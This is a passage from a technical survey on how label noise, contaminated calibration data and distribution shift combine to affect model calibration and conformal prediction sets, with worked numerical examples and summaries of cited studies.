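The main experiment can't give an interaction contrast, because there is nothing to detect without foreign images. A second experiment comes closer. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues trained classifiers on half of the bird species or aircraft models in an image collection, with varying amounts of random label noise. The detectors then had to flag images from the other half, which were sorted into three levels of difficulty. More noise and harder images both lowered the AUROC, and the paper calls them "orthogonal bottlenecks".

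That description doesn't mean the effects add. Both effects push the AUROC towards 50%, so noise can lower it less when detection is already poor. If noise lowers the AUROC from 90% to 75% on easy images, it can't also take 15 points from an AUROC of 60% on hard ones unless the detector becomes worse than guessing.

### Several shifts at once

The largest combined experiment measures only accuracy. Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, tested 26 methods on 168 pairs of training and test data and trained more than 100,000 models. They created three kinds of shift by choosing which images to train on:

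- A spurious correlation links the class to something irrelevant. For example, almost all training squares are red, all ellipses yellow and all hearts blue, while the test images have every combination.
- Uneven data means that some values, such as red objects, are rare in training.
- Unseen data means that some values, such as one background colour, are missing from training.

Combining shifts usually lowered accuracy further. The exception was the spurious correlation, which lowered accuracy the most by itself and by about as much when the other shifts were present. This matches the dominant rule above, where only the strongest effect counts, but it is still an interaction. Suppose accuracy is 90% without a shift, 50% with the spurious correlation, 80% with an unseen background and 50% with both. The new background lowers accuracy by 10 points alone and by nothing when the correlation is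 present, so the contrast is 50 − 50 − 80 + 90 = +10 points.

This is probably because a model that has learned to classify by colour already does badly on the test images, so changing the background can't lower its accuracy much further. In the example with three shapes and three colours, such a model would be right on a third of the test images, the same as guessing, whatever the background.

These results don't carry over to calibration, because confidence can change while accuracy stays the same. A model that classifies images by colour might have an accuracy of 33% and a confidence of 95%. If a second shift, such as an unfamiliar background, lowered its confidence to 70%, its accuracy would still be 33%, but its signed gap would fall from 62 to 37 points.

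The ranking of the methods was fairly stable. A method that improved accuracy under one shift tended to do so under the others, even if its designers had targeted only one. Simple random changes to the training images worked best overall. Jeon and colleagues found that the shifts interacted, but this did not greatly change which methods to prefer.

### Faults that occur together in practice

Real datasets contain combinations of faults that no experimenter chose. *When Data Quality Issues Collide* (Dapaah and Grabowski, 2025) examined 374 datasets for software defect prediction, in which a model predicts which parts of a program contain bugs. It measured five faults in each dataset: far fewer buggy parts than working ones, overlap between the two classes, irrelevant features, noise in the features, and outliers. Even noise in the features, the least common fault, occurred alongside others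 in more than 93% of the datasets.

They trained five standard classifiers on each dataset, then fitted a second model to relate the strength of each fault to the classifiers' performance. Overlap between the classes was the most consistently harmful fault. Outliers improved performance when a dataset had few irrelevant features, so deleting outliers automatically could do harm. If this pattern is causal, outliers and irrelevant features interact in their effect on predictive performance, not on the classifiers' confidence.

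There are three reasons for caution. Dapaah and Grabowski didn't add outliers to some datasets and leave others alone, so datasets with many outliers may differ in other ways. Many of the 374 datasets also come from the same project, for example 23 from the search engine Elasticsearch, which makes them less informative than 374 unrelated datasets would be. Finally, faults almost always occur together. Few datasets have only one fault and hardly any have none, so two or three of the four conditions in a contrast are nearly empty, and the second model estimates them by extrapolating from the available datasets.

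A kidney disease model from May 2026 is an example of the same difficulty. On external data, its ECE was 0.68, so its predicted probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by 68 percentage points on average. The share of patients with the disease had changed, and seven of the model's input features were missing. The test on the original data had also been too easy.

Comparing the original result with the external one can't show how much each of these contributed. The changed share of patients and the missing features could each occur with or without the other, which gives four conditions, but the comparison includes only the one with neither and the one with both. The easy test may have hidden overconfidence that was there from the start, which would make the decline look larger than it was, though it can't cause errors on external patients.

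The original data alone could partly separate the causes of the error. Removing the same seven features from the original test set would show the effect of losing them without a change in population. Reweighting the original patients to match the new group's disease prevalence would show the effect of that change, and doing both would show the combined effect. Any error still unexplained would have to come from other differences between the two groups of patients.

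### Changed rankings and interactions

Many of these studies compare methods and report that their ranking changes in worse conditions. For example, *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification* (Detavernier and De Bock, 2026) compares two ways of judging whether a prediction is reliable, using 14 tabular datasets and combining small training sets with corrupted features. An uncertainty measure, such as one minus the model's confidence, estimates how uncertain the prediction is. A robustness measure calculates how much the model's learned probabilities could change before it would predict a different class.

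Detavernier and De Bock compared the measures by removing the least reliable predictions first, one by one, and averaging the accuracy of those that remained. This tests how well a measure ranks predictions, not whether it is calibrated. For naive Bayes, a simple classifier, one robustness measure was best on six of the 14 datasets in the standard setting. It was best on nine when there were only 50 training examples and 20% of their feature values were replaced. Its average score over the 14 datasets was 0.7 points below that of plain confidence in the first setting and 1.3 points above it in the second.

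The paper also tests all nine combinations of three training set sizes and three corruption rates, but shows the full grid for only one dataset. On that dataset, the advantage of the robustness measures grew as the training set shrank and, more clearly, as corruption increased. For the other 13 datasets, the paper reports only the standard setting and the worst combination, so the separate effects of training set size and corruption are unknown.

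A changed ranking doesn't show that two imperfections interact. In this invented example, the first four columns of numbers are ECEs in percent.

| Method | Neither | First only | Second only | Both | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 10 | 10 | 12 | 0 |
| B | 5 | 9 | 9 | 13 | 0 |
| C | 8 | 10 | 10 | 20 | +8 |
| D | 5 | 7 | 7 | 17 | +8 |

B is better than A on clean data and with either imperfection alone, but worse with both. The effects add exactly for both methods. Each imperfection raises B's error by four points and A's by two, so both together raise B's error by four points more than A's, which is larger than B's lead on clean data. A developer who picks the winner of each separate test would choose B, while adding up the separate effects would correctly favor A. With C and D, the imperfections interact strongly, so adding the separate effects badly underestimates the joint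 error. But D is better by three points in every condition, so the separate tests still identify the better method.

The evidence that rankings of methods change is fairly good. They changed under shift alone in the 2019 digit experiment, with noisy labels for the out-of-distribution detectors, and with small, corrupted training sets on the tabular data. In the engineering benchmark, Lawal and colleagues found no systematic difference between methods under hard shift, but they also found none on the random splits using the same statistical test. With only seven datasets, the test could easily miss real differences, so the benchmark adds less evidence than it seems to.

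There is less evidence for interactions, and little of it concerns calibration. The clearest interaction, between a spurious correlation and other shifts, is in accuracy. The textures in the calibration data reversed an effect on the ECE, but this could happen without any interaction in the signed gap. In the engine data, the effects on coverage were additive to within rounding. None of these experiments reports calibration for all four combinations of label noise (present or absent) and population (original or new).

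## Prediction sets built on noisy or contaminated data

Bad calibration data affect split conformal prediction sets only through the threshold, the one calibration score that the method applies to every new case, so we can often predict which way the threshold will move. Wrong labels usually raise it, which makes the sets larger than necessary, but they still contain the truth often enough. Some errors lower it, which makes the sets miss the truth too often.

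### Why wrong labels usually make the sets too large

In *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise*, Einbinder, Bates and colleagues (2022) calibrated an image classifier with labels from a single annotator. They checked its prediction sets against the majority vote of about 50 annotators, which differed from the single annotator's label on about 5% of the images. Coverage was about 93%, against a 90% target, and the sets were larger than those calibrated with majority labels.

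Wrong calibration labels tend to raise coverage above its target because a reasonably good model gives them low probabilities, and therefore high scores. Suppose the target is 90%, and 5% of the calibration labels are wrong and all score higher than every correct label. The threshold must lie above 90% of all scores, so it lies above 0.90/0.95, or 94.7%, of the scores for correct labels, which is the true coverage. In practice, coverage is usually somewhat lower because the model gives some of the wrong labels fairly high probabilities.

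In a talk also called *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise*, Romano (2023) gives an example with ten classes. For one image, the five most likely classes have probabilities of 50%, 30%, 10%, 5% and 2%, so a set with 90% coverage needs three labels. Replacing 10% of the labels with random ones changes these probabilities to 46%, 28%, 10%, 5.5% and 2.8%. The set now needs five labels, which contain the correct label 97% of the time.

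The general condition is that, for every threshold t,

P(score of recorded label ≤ t) ≤ P(score of true label ≤ t).

If this holds, coverage of the true labels is at least 1−α. Romano points out that whether it holds depends on the data, the noise, the model and the choice of score. Einbinder and colleagues prove that it holds for uniform noise if the model ranks the classes in the right order. Their proof uses a common score that adds up class probabilities from the most likely class downwards. They prove a similar result for numerical answers with symmetric random errors, if the true values for any given input have a single, symmetric peak.

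For uniform noise, a short calculation gives the size of the effect. Suppose a share ε of the labels is replaced with a random one of K classes. A random label falls inside a prediction set with a probability equal to the set's size divided by K, so

observed coverage = (1−ε) × true coverage + ε × (average set size / K).

Calibration sets the coverage of the observed, noisy labels to 1−α. If there are ten classes and a fraction ε = 0.05 of the labels are replaced uniformly at random, a prediction set with two labels on average contains a random label 20% of the time. With α = 0.1, the coverage of the true labels is therefore (0.90 − 0.05 × 0.2)/0.95, or 93.7%.

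*Exploring the Noise Robustness of Online Conformal Prediction* (Xi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) derives the same gap for a method that adjusts its threshold after each new label. Coverage is too high if the average set contains less than a fraction 1−α of all classes, and too low if it contains more. With ten classes and α = 0.1, coverage is too low only if the sets contain more than nine labels on average, which happens only if the model is very poor.

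Prediction sets can be safe but too large to be useful. Xi and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, with a noise rate of ε = 0.15 and α = 0.1. The average set had 171 labels, compared with 13 after they corrected for the noise. The sets were so large because the noise rate was higher than α. A small set that always contains the right label matches only about 85% of the recorded labels, short of the 90% target, so the method adds labels until the sets include enough of the random ones by chance.

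### When wrong labels make the sets too small

Sesia, Wang and Tong (2024), in *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels*, study a version of conformal prediction with a separate threshold for each class. For a class k, let F_k(t) be the share of its true members whose score for that class is at most t. Let F̃_k(t) be the same share among the examples that annotators recorded as k. The difference is the coverage inflation factor:

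Δ_k(t) = F_k(t) − F̃_k(t).

Coverage for the true members of class k is at least 1−α plus the expected value of Δ_k at the threshold. If no two scores are equal, coverage exceeds this bound by at most 1/(n_k+1), where n_k is the number of calibration examples recorded as k. The sets are therefore too large on average when Δ_k is positive and too small when it is clearly negative. These results hold regardless of how the labels came to be wrong.

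For example, suppose 10% of tumour X-rays are blurry, the model gives "tumour" a low probability on them, and annotators label them all as healthy. Only sharp X-rays are then labelled as tumours. A threshold that includes 90% of these includes none of the blurry ones, so it covers only 81% of real tumours, and Δ_k is 0.81 − 0.90 = −0.09. Coverage measured with labels from the same annotators would still be 90%.

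Sesia and colleagues prove that Δ_k is never negative under two conditions. The chance of each wrong label must depend only on the true class, and at every threshold, true members of class k must fall below it at least as often as members of any other class. The X-ray example violates the first condition. The second is plausible for an accurate model, but Sesia and colleagues say it is unclear how to check it in practice. *Set-Valued Policy Learning* (2026) describes a weaker requirement for overall coverage, which is that the factor, computed over all classes together, must be non-negative only at the threshold used.

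In their simulations, Einbinder and colleagues found three kinds of noise that lowered coverage below the target:

- Annotators record the rarest class as the most common one.
- Recorded values move towards the average, as when reviewers avoid extreme ratings. The calibration errors are then too small, and so are the ranges.
- Recorded values are too high, both in the training data and in the calibration data.

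Biased label noise in the training data can interact with biased label noise in the calibration data. When Einbinder and colleagues trained the model on correct values and biased only the calibration data, coverage did not fall below the target. Biased training data alone can't push coverage below the target either, because the coverage guarantee holds for any model.

An example shows why both are needed. Suppose every recorded house price is €30,000 too high. A model trained on correct prices makes calibration errors of around €30,000, so its ranges become wide enough to include the true prices. A model trained on the recorded prices learns the bias, so its calibration errors look normal and its ranges stay narrow, but they are all €30,000 too high.

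Einbinder and colleagues conclude that correcting for label noise is unnecessary unless the data or noise is pathological. That is too optimistic. They themselves note that medical annotators may well record rare abnormal cases as normal, and the blurry X-rays are not adversarial.

### Correcting the threshold for wrong labels

For uniform noise with a known rate, one can subtract the random labels' contribution from the observed scores:

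share of true labels with scores ≤ t = (share of recorded labels − ε × share of random labels) / (1−ε).

The share of random labels is easy to calculate because the model gives every class a score. Penso, whose correction for calibration error appeared earlier, looks for the threshold at which the corrected share reaches 1−α. For more general noise, Sesia and colleagues estimate Δ_k from the recorded labels and a noise matrix, then adjust the threshold to cancel it. On images like those in the single-annotator experiment, their sets were smaller than the standard ones and still reached 90% coverage. *Efficient Conformal Prediction for Regression Models under Label Noise* (2025) estimates the noise-free threshold for numerical answers.

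Another option is to clean the labels first. *Label Noise Cleaning for Supervised Classification via Bernoulli Random Sampling* (2026) reduced the share of wrong calibration labels in a real dataset from 4.6% to less than 0.9%. This made the prediction sets smaller for every calibration set size tested, and coverage stayed above the 90% target.

A correction based on the wrong noise rate can do more harm than no correction. In the ten-class example, a developer who assumes a noise rate of 10% when the true rate is 5% would lower the true coverage to about 86%, compared with 93.7% without any correction. Ignoring uniform noise is usually safe for prediction sets, but not for calibration error.

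### Contamination in training and in calibration

Contamination can change the inputs as well as the labels. Zhang and colleagues, whose October 2026 paper on Huber contamination is the source of the definition in the first section, analyse how contamination affects split conformal ranges for numerical answers. They assume that a share δ₁ of the training records and a share δ₂ of the calibration records come from arbitrary distributions, which may differ from each other. The test data are clean, and the target population does not shift.

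The two kinds of contamination work differently. Foreign training records change the model's predictions, while foreign calibration records change which score becomes the threshold. Zhang and colleagues compare the resulting range with an ideal one, built from unlimited clean data. If δ₂ is below α and the samples are large enough, the half-width differs from the ideal one by at most the sum of these four terms, with high probability:

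| Term | Source of the difference | With unlimited data |
|---|---|---|
| η | The model learns from a limited number of clean records | Disappears |
| L × (δ₁ + √(log n₁ / n₁)) | Foreign training records move the predictions | Lδ₁ remains |
| (√(log(2/γ) / 2n₂) + 2/n₂) / ((1−δ₂)r₀) | The threshold comes from a limited number of scores | Disappears |
| δ₂(1−α) / ((1−δ₂)r₀) | Foreign calibration records move the threshold | Remains |

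Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of training and calibration records, and γ is a failure probability that the analyst chooses. The bound on the full length of the range is twice the sum.

L measures how sensitive the training method is. Replacing a share of the training records can change a prediction by at most L times that share. For regularised linear median regression, L = B²/λ, where B limits the size of the inputs and λ is the strength of the regularisation. Stronger regularisation therefore reduces how much replaced records can change predictions, but it can also make the model less accurate on clean data.

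The remaining quantity, r₀, is the lowest density of clean scores near the threshold. The threshold is defined by its rank, so if foreign records push it past another 5% of the clean scores, it moves further where those scores are sparse. Because scores usually thin out towards the largest errors, each additional foreign record tends to move the threshold further than the last.

Clarkson and colleagues (2024) had earlier bounded the effect of calibration contamination. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, that bound multiplies δ₂ by the distance between the clean and foreign score distributions and by a factor that grows with the square root of n₂, so a hundred times more calibration data makes it about ten times looser. In the newer bound, more data shrink the sampling term and leave the contamination term unchanged. The older bound also has no limit if the foreign scores can be arbitrarily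 large. However, it can be tighter when the foreign scores closely resemble the clean ones. If the two distributions are identical, it correctly gives zero, while the newer bound still includes a worst-case contamination term.

### How far the threshold can move

Zhang and colleagues also derive the exact worst case when only the calibration data are contaminated. Suppose the clean scores are absolute values of standard normal draws, written |N(0,1)|, and α = 0.1. Let F(t) be the share of clean scores that are at most t. With clean calibration data, the threshold q solves F(q) = 0.90, which gives a half-width of 1.645.

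Now let 5% of the calibration records be foreign. There are two extremes:

- If all the foreign scores are very large, the threshold solves 0.95 × F(q) = 0.90. Then F(q) = 0.947 and q = 1.938.
- If all the foreign scores are zero, it solves 0.95 × F(q) + 0.05 = 0.90. Then F(q) = 0.895 and q = 1.620.

Every other foreign distribution gives a half-width between 1.620 and 1.938. Since F(q) is the share of clean cases inside the range, clean coverage lies between 0.895 and 0.947. The range can become 18% wider but only 1.5% narrower. The general bound is looser, because its last term allows the half-width to change by about 0.39, while the largest possible change is 0.29.

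The next table repeats the calculation for other values of δ₂.

| δ₂ | Smallest half-width | Largest half-width | Clean coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.645 | 1.645 | 0.900 |
| 0.05 | 1.620 | 1.938 | 0.895–0.947 |
| 0.08 | 1.604 | 2.295 | 0.891–0.978 |
| 0.09 | 1.599 | 2.543 | 0.890–0.989 |
| 0.099 | 1.594 | 3.261 | 0.889–0.999 |
| 0.10 | 1.593 | no limit | 0.889–1 |

The largest half-width has no limit once δ₂ reaches α, because the clean scores then make up no more than 90% of the data and can't fill all the ranks below the threshold. In the earlier example, the rule picks the 90th smallest of 99 calibration scores. If nine records are foreign and have huge scores, the 90th is still the largest clean score. With a tenth such record, the 90th is a foreign score, and that score sets the width of the range.

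The breakdown point describes the worst case, so a particular kind of contamination may widen the ranges much less. In most of their tests on the Abalone shellfish dataset, Zhang and colleagues found that more realistic contamination, such as shifted answers or noisier measurements, widened the ranges less than a single extreme foreign score did. But ranges can become extremely wide even when δ₂ is slightly below α, because the number of foreign records is random. In one set of draws with δ₂ = 0.10 and 5,000 records, the actual share of foreign records varied from 9.0% to 10.7%.

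### Restoring coverage

If δ₂ is known, a small change to the target guarantees the promised coverage on clean data. Instead of α, the developer uses

α′ = α(1−δ₂).

Zhang and colleagues credit this correction to *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022). In the example, α′ = 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095. The method then covers at least 90.5% of the mixture of clean and foreign cases, so

0.95 × clean coverage + 0.05 × foreign coverage ≥ 0.905.

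Foreign coverage can't exceed 1, so clean coverage is at least (0.905 − 0.05)/0.95 = 0.90. If the foreign scores are all zero, the corrected half-width is exactly 1.645 again.

The correction protects only against ranges that are too narrow. If the foreign scores are large, it widens ranges that were already too wide, from 1.938 to 1.983. But Zhang and colleagues prove that no smaller adjustment is safe in general, because for any α′ above α(1−δ₂), some combination of clean and foreign distributions leaves clean coverage below 1−α. The more obvious correction, α − δ₂, is larger than necessary and gives infinite ranges when δ₂ = α.

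The correction was tested with foreign records that had very low scores, with δ₂ raised in small steps from 0 to 0.95. Mean coverage stayed between 0.897 and 0.904 on simulated data and ranged from 0.886 to 0.934 on four real datasets. The correction still works when δ₂ is above α because the breakdown affects only the width of the ranges, and ranges that are far too wide still contain the truth.

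When contaminating records have large scores, a developer may prefer to remove them. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025) study this in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* for conformal methods that flag unusual cases, such as fraudulent payments. Undetected fraud in the reference data usually makes these methods too cautious, so they miss more fraud.

Deleting the highest scores can overcorrect, because some of them belong to clean cases. If all the data were clean, deleting the top 5% of scores would reduce coverage from 90% to 0.90 × 0.95, or 85.5%. Bashari and colleagues instead have a person check the highest-scoring records, perhaps 50 of them, and delete only the outliers. This improved detection on real datasets while keeping false alarms under control.

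### Both kinds of contamination together

Zhang and colleagues also ran a simulation in which they varied δ₁ and δ₂ together, raising δ₁ from 0 to 0.30 and δ₂ from 0 to 0.11. They used 5,000 training records, 5,000 calibration records and α = 0.1, and averaged the results over 20 runs. Every foreign record was the same point, with an answer of −80, while the clean answers were mostly within a few units of zero.

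Training contamination alone moved the ranges' length steadily further from the ideal. Replacing 1% of the training records changed the most affected prediction by about 0.56, while the noise in the clean answers had a standard deviation of 1. Calibration contamination alone had a modest effect when δ₂ was small and a very large one as δ₂ approached 0.1. When both were present, more training contamination increased the deviation at every level of calibration contamination, and the paper says the effects "compound".

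That description fits effects that add as well as effects that amplify each other. The theory doesn't show which occurs either. The bound has separate terms for δ₁ and δ₂ and none for their combination, but this is because the proof bounds each step separately and adds the results, so the effects themselves need not be additive.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that, in a simple model, the worst-case deviation is at least a constant fraction of a similar sum. This doesn't show that the two effects add. The larger of two terms is always at least half their sum, so the result would hold even if only the larger effect counted.

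Two invented cases, based on the |N(0,1)| example with δ₂ = 0.05, show how much the joint effect can vary. In case A, foreign training records make all the model's errors on clean data 1.5 times as large, and foreign calibration records always have very large scores. In case B, a flexible model learns to predict the foreign records perfectly without getting worse on the clean ones. Foreign calibration records therefore have very large scores if the training data were clean, and scores of zero if the training data were contaminated.

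| Contaminated data | A: half-width | A: clean coverage | B: half-width | B: clean coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.645 | 0.900 | 1.645 | 0.900 |
| Training only | 2.467 | 0.900 | 1.645 | 0.900 |
| Calibration only | 1.938 | 0.947 | 1.938 | 0.947 |
| Both | 2.907 | 0.947 | 1.620 | 0.895 |
| Contrast | +0.147 | 0 | −0.318 | −0.052 |

In case A, the two kinds of contamination amplify each other's effect on the width of the ranges, but their effects on coverage add exactly. A result about width, like the bound, therefore can't show whether they interact in their effect on coverage. In case B, training contamination reverses the effect of calibration contamination, so the same foreign records that made the ranges too wide now make them slightly too narrow. This resembles the example of the biased house prices, where the model had also learned the flaw in the calibration data.

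The simulation could not have produced case B, because Zhang and colleagues limited all predictions to between −20 and 20. The model's error on a foreign record was therefore always at least 60, far larger than its errors on clean data, so foreign calibration records could only widen the ranges. Contamination that a model can learn, such as cartoons in a collection of pet photographs, may behave more like case B. The correction α(1−δ₂) still restores 90% coverage there, because it requires no assumption about the foreign scores.

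## Prediction sets when the population also shifts

In the half-width example, clean calibration data gave ranges of ±1.645, and 5% extreme outliers widened them to ±1.938. In both cases, the model's errors had a standard deviation of 1 when people used it. Here, that standard deviation is 1.3 instead.

| Calibration data | Half-width | Coverage, original population | Coverage, new population |
|---|---|---|---|
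| Clean | 1.645 | 0.900 | 0.794 |
| 5% extreme outliers | 1.938 | 0.947 | 0.864 |

Removing the outliers lowers coverage on the new population by seven points. This is masking, because the outliers make the ranges too wide while the shift makes them too narrow. If the standard deviation had grown to 1.18 instead of 1.3, the two effects would have cancelled and coverage would have been 90%. The interaction contrast is 0.864 − 0.947 − 0.794 + 0.900 = +0.023, which means the outliers add more coverage after the shift than before it. This happens because, after the shift, more errors lie just outside the narrower range.

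I chose the numbers to produce this result, so they don't justify using dirty data. The extra width depends on how many outliers there are, not on how far the population has moved. If the foreign records had scores of zero instead of huge ones, the half-width would be 1.620 and coverage on the new population would be 78.7%. The correct half-width is 1.3 × 1.645 = 2.138, which neither dataset gives.

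How to adjust the prediction sets depends on why the errors grew. The new population may contain more of the hard cases that were already in the calibration data, or the same cases may have become harder to predict.

### Reweighting the calibration data

If only the mix of inputs has changed, a developer can make the calibration data resemble the new population by counting some records more than others. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, introduced this method, called weighted conformal prediction. For each new input, it works as follows:

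1. Give every calibration record a weight, the ratio of how common its input is in the new population to how common it was in the old one. Weight the new input in the same way.
2. Divide each weight by the sum of all the weights, including the new input's.
3. Sort the calibration scores and add up their shares of the weight, starting from the lowest score, until the total reaches 1−α. The score at that point is the threshold.
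4. If the calibration records' shares never add up to 1−α, return an infinite range.

Suppose 800 of 1,000 calibration photographs were taken during the day and 200 at night, and the new population is 20% day and 80% night. Each daytime photograph gets a weight of 0.25, and each nighttime photograph gets a weight of 4.

The weights don't require labels from the new population. Tibshirani and colleagues train a classifier to tell new inputs from old ones. If the classifier gives an input probability p of being new, that input's weight is p/(1−p), up to a constant that cancels in step 2.

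One test used measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections, with 5,000 random splits of the data and a coverage target of 90%. After an artificial shift in the inputs, ordinary prediction ranges covered 82.2% of cases. Weighted ranges covered 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with estimated ones.

Coverage varied more from split to split with weights, because a few records carry much of the total weight. A common formula for the effective number of records is (Σw)² / Σw². In the photograph example it gives 308, so the 1,000 weighted records are about as informative as 308 equally weighted ones. The formula can be too pessimistic or too optimistic about a particular threshold, whose precision depends on how the weights relate to the largest scores. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) considers a subgroup that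 makes up 0.05% of the old population and about 1% of the new one, so its members have a weight of about 21. Older bounds divide the size of the calibration set by 21. Pournaderi's bound for a 95% target divides it by only about 5, because the subgroup is still a small part of the new population.

Large weights can also make the ranges infinite. According to *Sketched Calibration for Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (2026), this happens exactly when the calibration records hold less than 1−α of the total weight. If 99 records have weights that sum to 99 and α = 0.1, the range is infinite for any new input with a weight above 11. This is probably why the weighted method in the engineering benchmark so often gave no range under hard shift.

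Weighted conformal prediction assumes that the relationship between input and label has not changed. In the half-width example, it restores 90% coverage if the larger errors come from a new mix of inputs. If the same inputs have become less predictable, every weight is 1 and coverage stays at 79.4%. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes a language model that answers the same questions as before, but under pressure from a transcript of its peers. Weighting had no effect on coverage because the questions had not changed.

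A related method does not need such precise weights. Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, assume that the new population mixes known groups in unknown proportions. They train a classifier to recognise the groups and weight each group's calibration scores by its estimated share. One version averages the classifier's outputs over all the new inputs, so the classifier only has to get the shares right on average. The method still assumes that nothing has changed within the groups.

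### When heavy weights fall on bad records

Weighting treats every calibration record as genuine, so it multiplies the influence of bad records as well as good ones. If 50 of the 1,000 photographs are extreme outliers, their effect depends on where they are.

| Location of the 50 outliers | Share of records | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|
| All among daytime photographs | 5% | 1.25% |
| 40 by day, 10 by night | 5% | 5% |
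| All among nighttime photographs | 5% | 20% |

In the last row, the outliers hold more than α = 10% of the weight, so they set the threshold and the range can become arbitrarily wide. If the outliers were all nighttime photographs, 25 of them, or 2.5% of the records, would be enough. Without weights, it would take 10% of the records. Pournaderi's subgroup is less dangerous than its weight of 21 suggests, because its members together hold only about 1% of the total weight.

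Weighting can also remove contamination. If the calibration set includes cartoons but the new inputs don't, a good classifier gives the cartoons weights close to zero. But if the sample of new inputs is contaminated in the same way, the cartoons keep their weight.

Capping the weights is a partial defence. Pournaderi shows that a cap can give narrower ranges but introduces a bias, which the developer can bound before seeing any labels. A cap of 2 on the nighttime weight would reduce the 50 nighttime outliers' share of the calibration weight only from 20% to 17%, and it would also reduce the share of all nighttime photographs from 80% to 67%.

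Wrong labels can do more harm than outliers because they can reduce coverage sharply. In the earlier tumour example, annotators record every blurry tumour as healthy, and the model gives those tumours low probabilities. Each class has its own threshold. At the first hospital 10% of images are blurry, and at the second 60% are. The developer knows the correct weights. The table shows the share of real tumours whose prediction set includes "tumour".

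| Hospital | Correct calibration labels | Blurry tumours recorded as healthy |
|---|---|---|
| First, 10% blurry | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Second, 60% blurry, with weights | 0.90 | 0.36 |

Weighting fully corrects for the shift when the labels are correct. With the wrong labels, the calibration records for "tumour" are all sharp images with equal weights, so weighting doesn't change the threshold. That threshold covers 90% of sharp tumours and no blurry ones. Only 40% of tumours are sharp after the shift, so overall coverage is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. The interaction contrast is 0.36 − 0.81 − 0.90 + 0.90 = −0.45. As before, a test with the annotators' own labels would not reveal the problem.

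Random label errors usually have the opposite effect. If 2% of daytime labels and 15% of nighttime labels are random, the overall rate of random labels is 4.6% in the calibration set but 12.4% after weighting. The weighted rate is above α, so the sets may become very large. A noise correction would need to use the weighted rate.

### A worst case for the link between input and label

Ai and Ren (2024), in *Not all distributional shifts are equal*, add protection against a changed link. Their method reweights for the inputs, as above, because the developer can observe that part of the shift. It then takes a worst case over the part that nobody can observe without labels:

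1. Choose a measure of distance between the old and new distributions of the label for a given input.
2. Choose a limit ρ on that distance.
3. Find the level at which an old coverage of β could fall no lower than 1−α for any new distribution within the limit.
4. Use the weighted threshold at level β instead of 1−α.

One such measure is the χ² divergence, the average squared difference between 1 and the ratio of new to old probabilities. For this measure, the lowest possible coverage is

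β − √(ρβ(1−β)).

In the half-width example, suppose the link has changed and the inputs have not. The χ² divergence between normal errors with standard deviations of 1.3 and 1 is about 0.38. Setting the formula equal to 0.90 gives β = 0.982, so the method uses the 98.2nd percentile of the clean scores, which is 2.37. Coverage on the new population is 93.1%. The range is 11% wider than 90% coverage requires, because the method also protects against shifts with the same divergence that would reduce coverage more.

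With ρ = 0, the method reduces to weighted conformal prediction. Ai and Ren argue that separating shift in the inputs from shift in the outcomes given those inputs avoids needlessly large prediction sets, since an older method took the worst case over the whole joint shift, including changes in the inputs that a developer could have measured. But the developer can't determine what ρ should be from unlabelled data.

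Raising the level to protect against a shift can also remove a method's tolerance of contamination. The 98.2nd percentile can tolerate only 1.8% extreme outliers, so the 5% in the contaminated dataset would make the range infinite. Without the worst-case step, the same outliers only widened the range to 1.938.

The worst-case step also makes errors in the weights more harmful. Ai and Ren prove that the guaranteed coverage falls by half the average absolute error in the weights, multiplied by the slope of the worst-case formula. The slope is 1 when ρ = 0 and about 3.2 here, so an average error of 0.04 would lower the guarantee by 2 points without the worst-case step and by 6.5 points with it. *Generalized Conformal Predictive Systems Under Distributional Shifts* (2026) instead allows for a whole range of plausible weights, but that widens the prediction sets further.

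Wrong calibration labels also create a difference in the link, so a large enough ρ can cover some of them. If an input has only one correct label and annotators record it 95% of the time, the χ² divergence is 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. But the limit has to hold for almost every input, so blurry images with 30% wrong labels would need a ρ of about 0.43. No finite ρ covers the tumour example, because annotators never record the correct label on a blurry tumour, so the ratio of new to old probabilities is infinite.

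### Small changes to every case and large changes to a few

Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, describe a shift with two numbers. Every score may move by up to ε, as when a camera adds a little noise to each image, and a fraction ρ of the scores may change to anything at all. Nobody needs to know which cases changed or why. Let F(q) be the share of old scores that are at most q. The worst-case threshold and the worst-case coverage are

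threshold = (1−α+ρ) quantile of the old scores + ε,

coverage at q = F(q−ε) − ρ.

In the half-width example, each score becomes 1.3 times as large. The lowest 98% of the old scores are below 2.33, so none of them moves by more than 0.3 × 2.33 = 0.70. The shift therefore fits within ε = 0.70 and ρ = 0.02. The 92nd percentile of the old scores is 1.75, and adding 0.70 gives a half-width of 2.45. For the original, unadjusted range, the second formula guarantees only F(0.945) − 0.02 = 63.5% coverage, while the actual coverage is 79.4%.

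The next table compares the prices of protection, assuming clean calibration data and a developer who knows the size of the shift.

| Protection | Half-width | Coverage, new population |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.645 | 0.794 |
| Exact correction | 2.138 | 0.900 |
| χ² worst case, ρ = 0.38 | 2.37 | 0.931 |
| Lévy–Prokhorov, ε = 0.70, ρ = 0.02 | 2.45 | 0.941 |
| Replacement only, ε = 0, ρ = 0.13 | Infinite | 1 |

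The last row treats the same shift as if 13% of the scores had been replaced and the rest left unchanged. Since 13% is more than α, no finite range guarantees the target coverage. How much the range must widen depends as much on how well the chosen measure fits the shift as on the shift's size. Weights handle a large change in the mix of inputs better than this framework does, because under the framework such a change may count as replacing most of the data.

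Contamination in the calibration data is a separate problem, but the correction from the previous section can be combined with this one. If a fraction δ of the calibration records is foreign, the developer takes the quantile at level

1 − (α−ρ)(1−δ)

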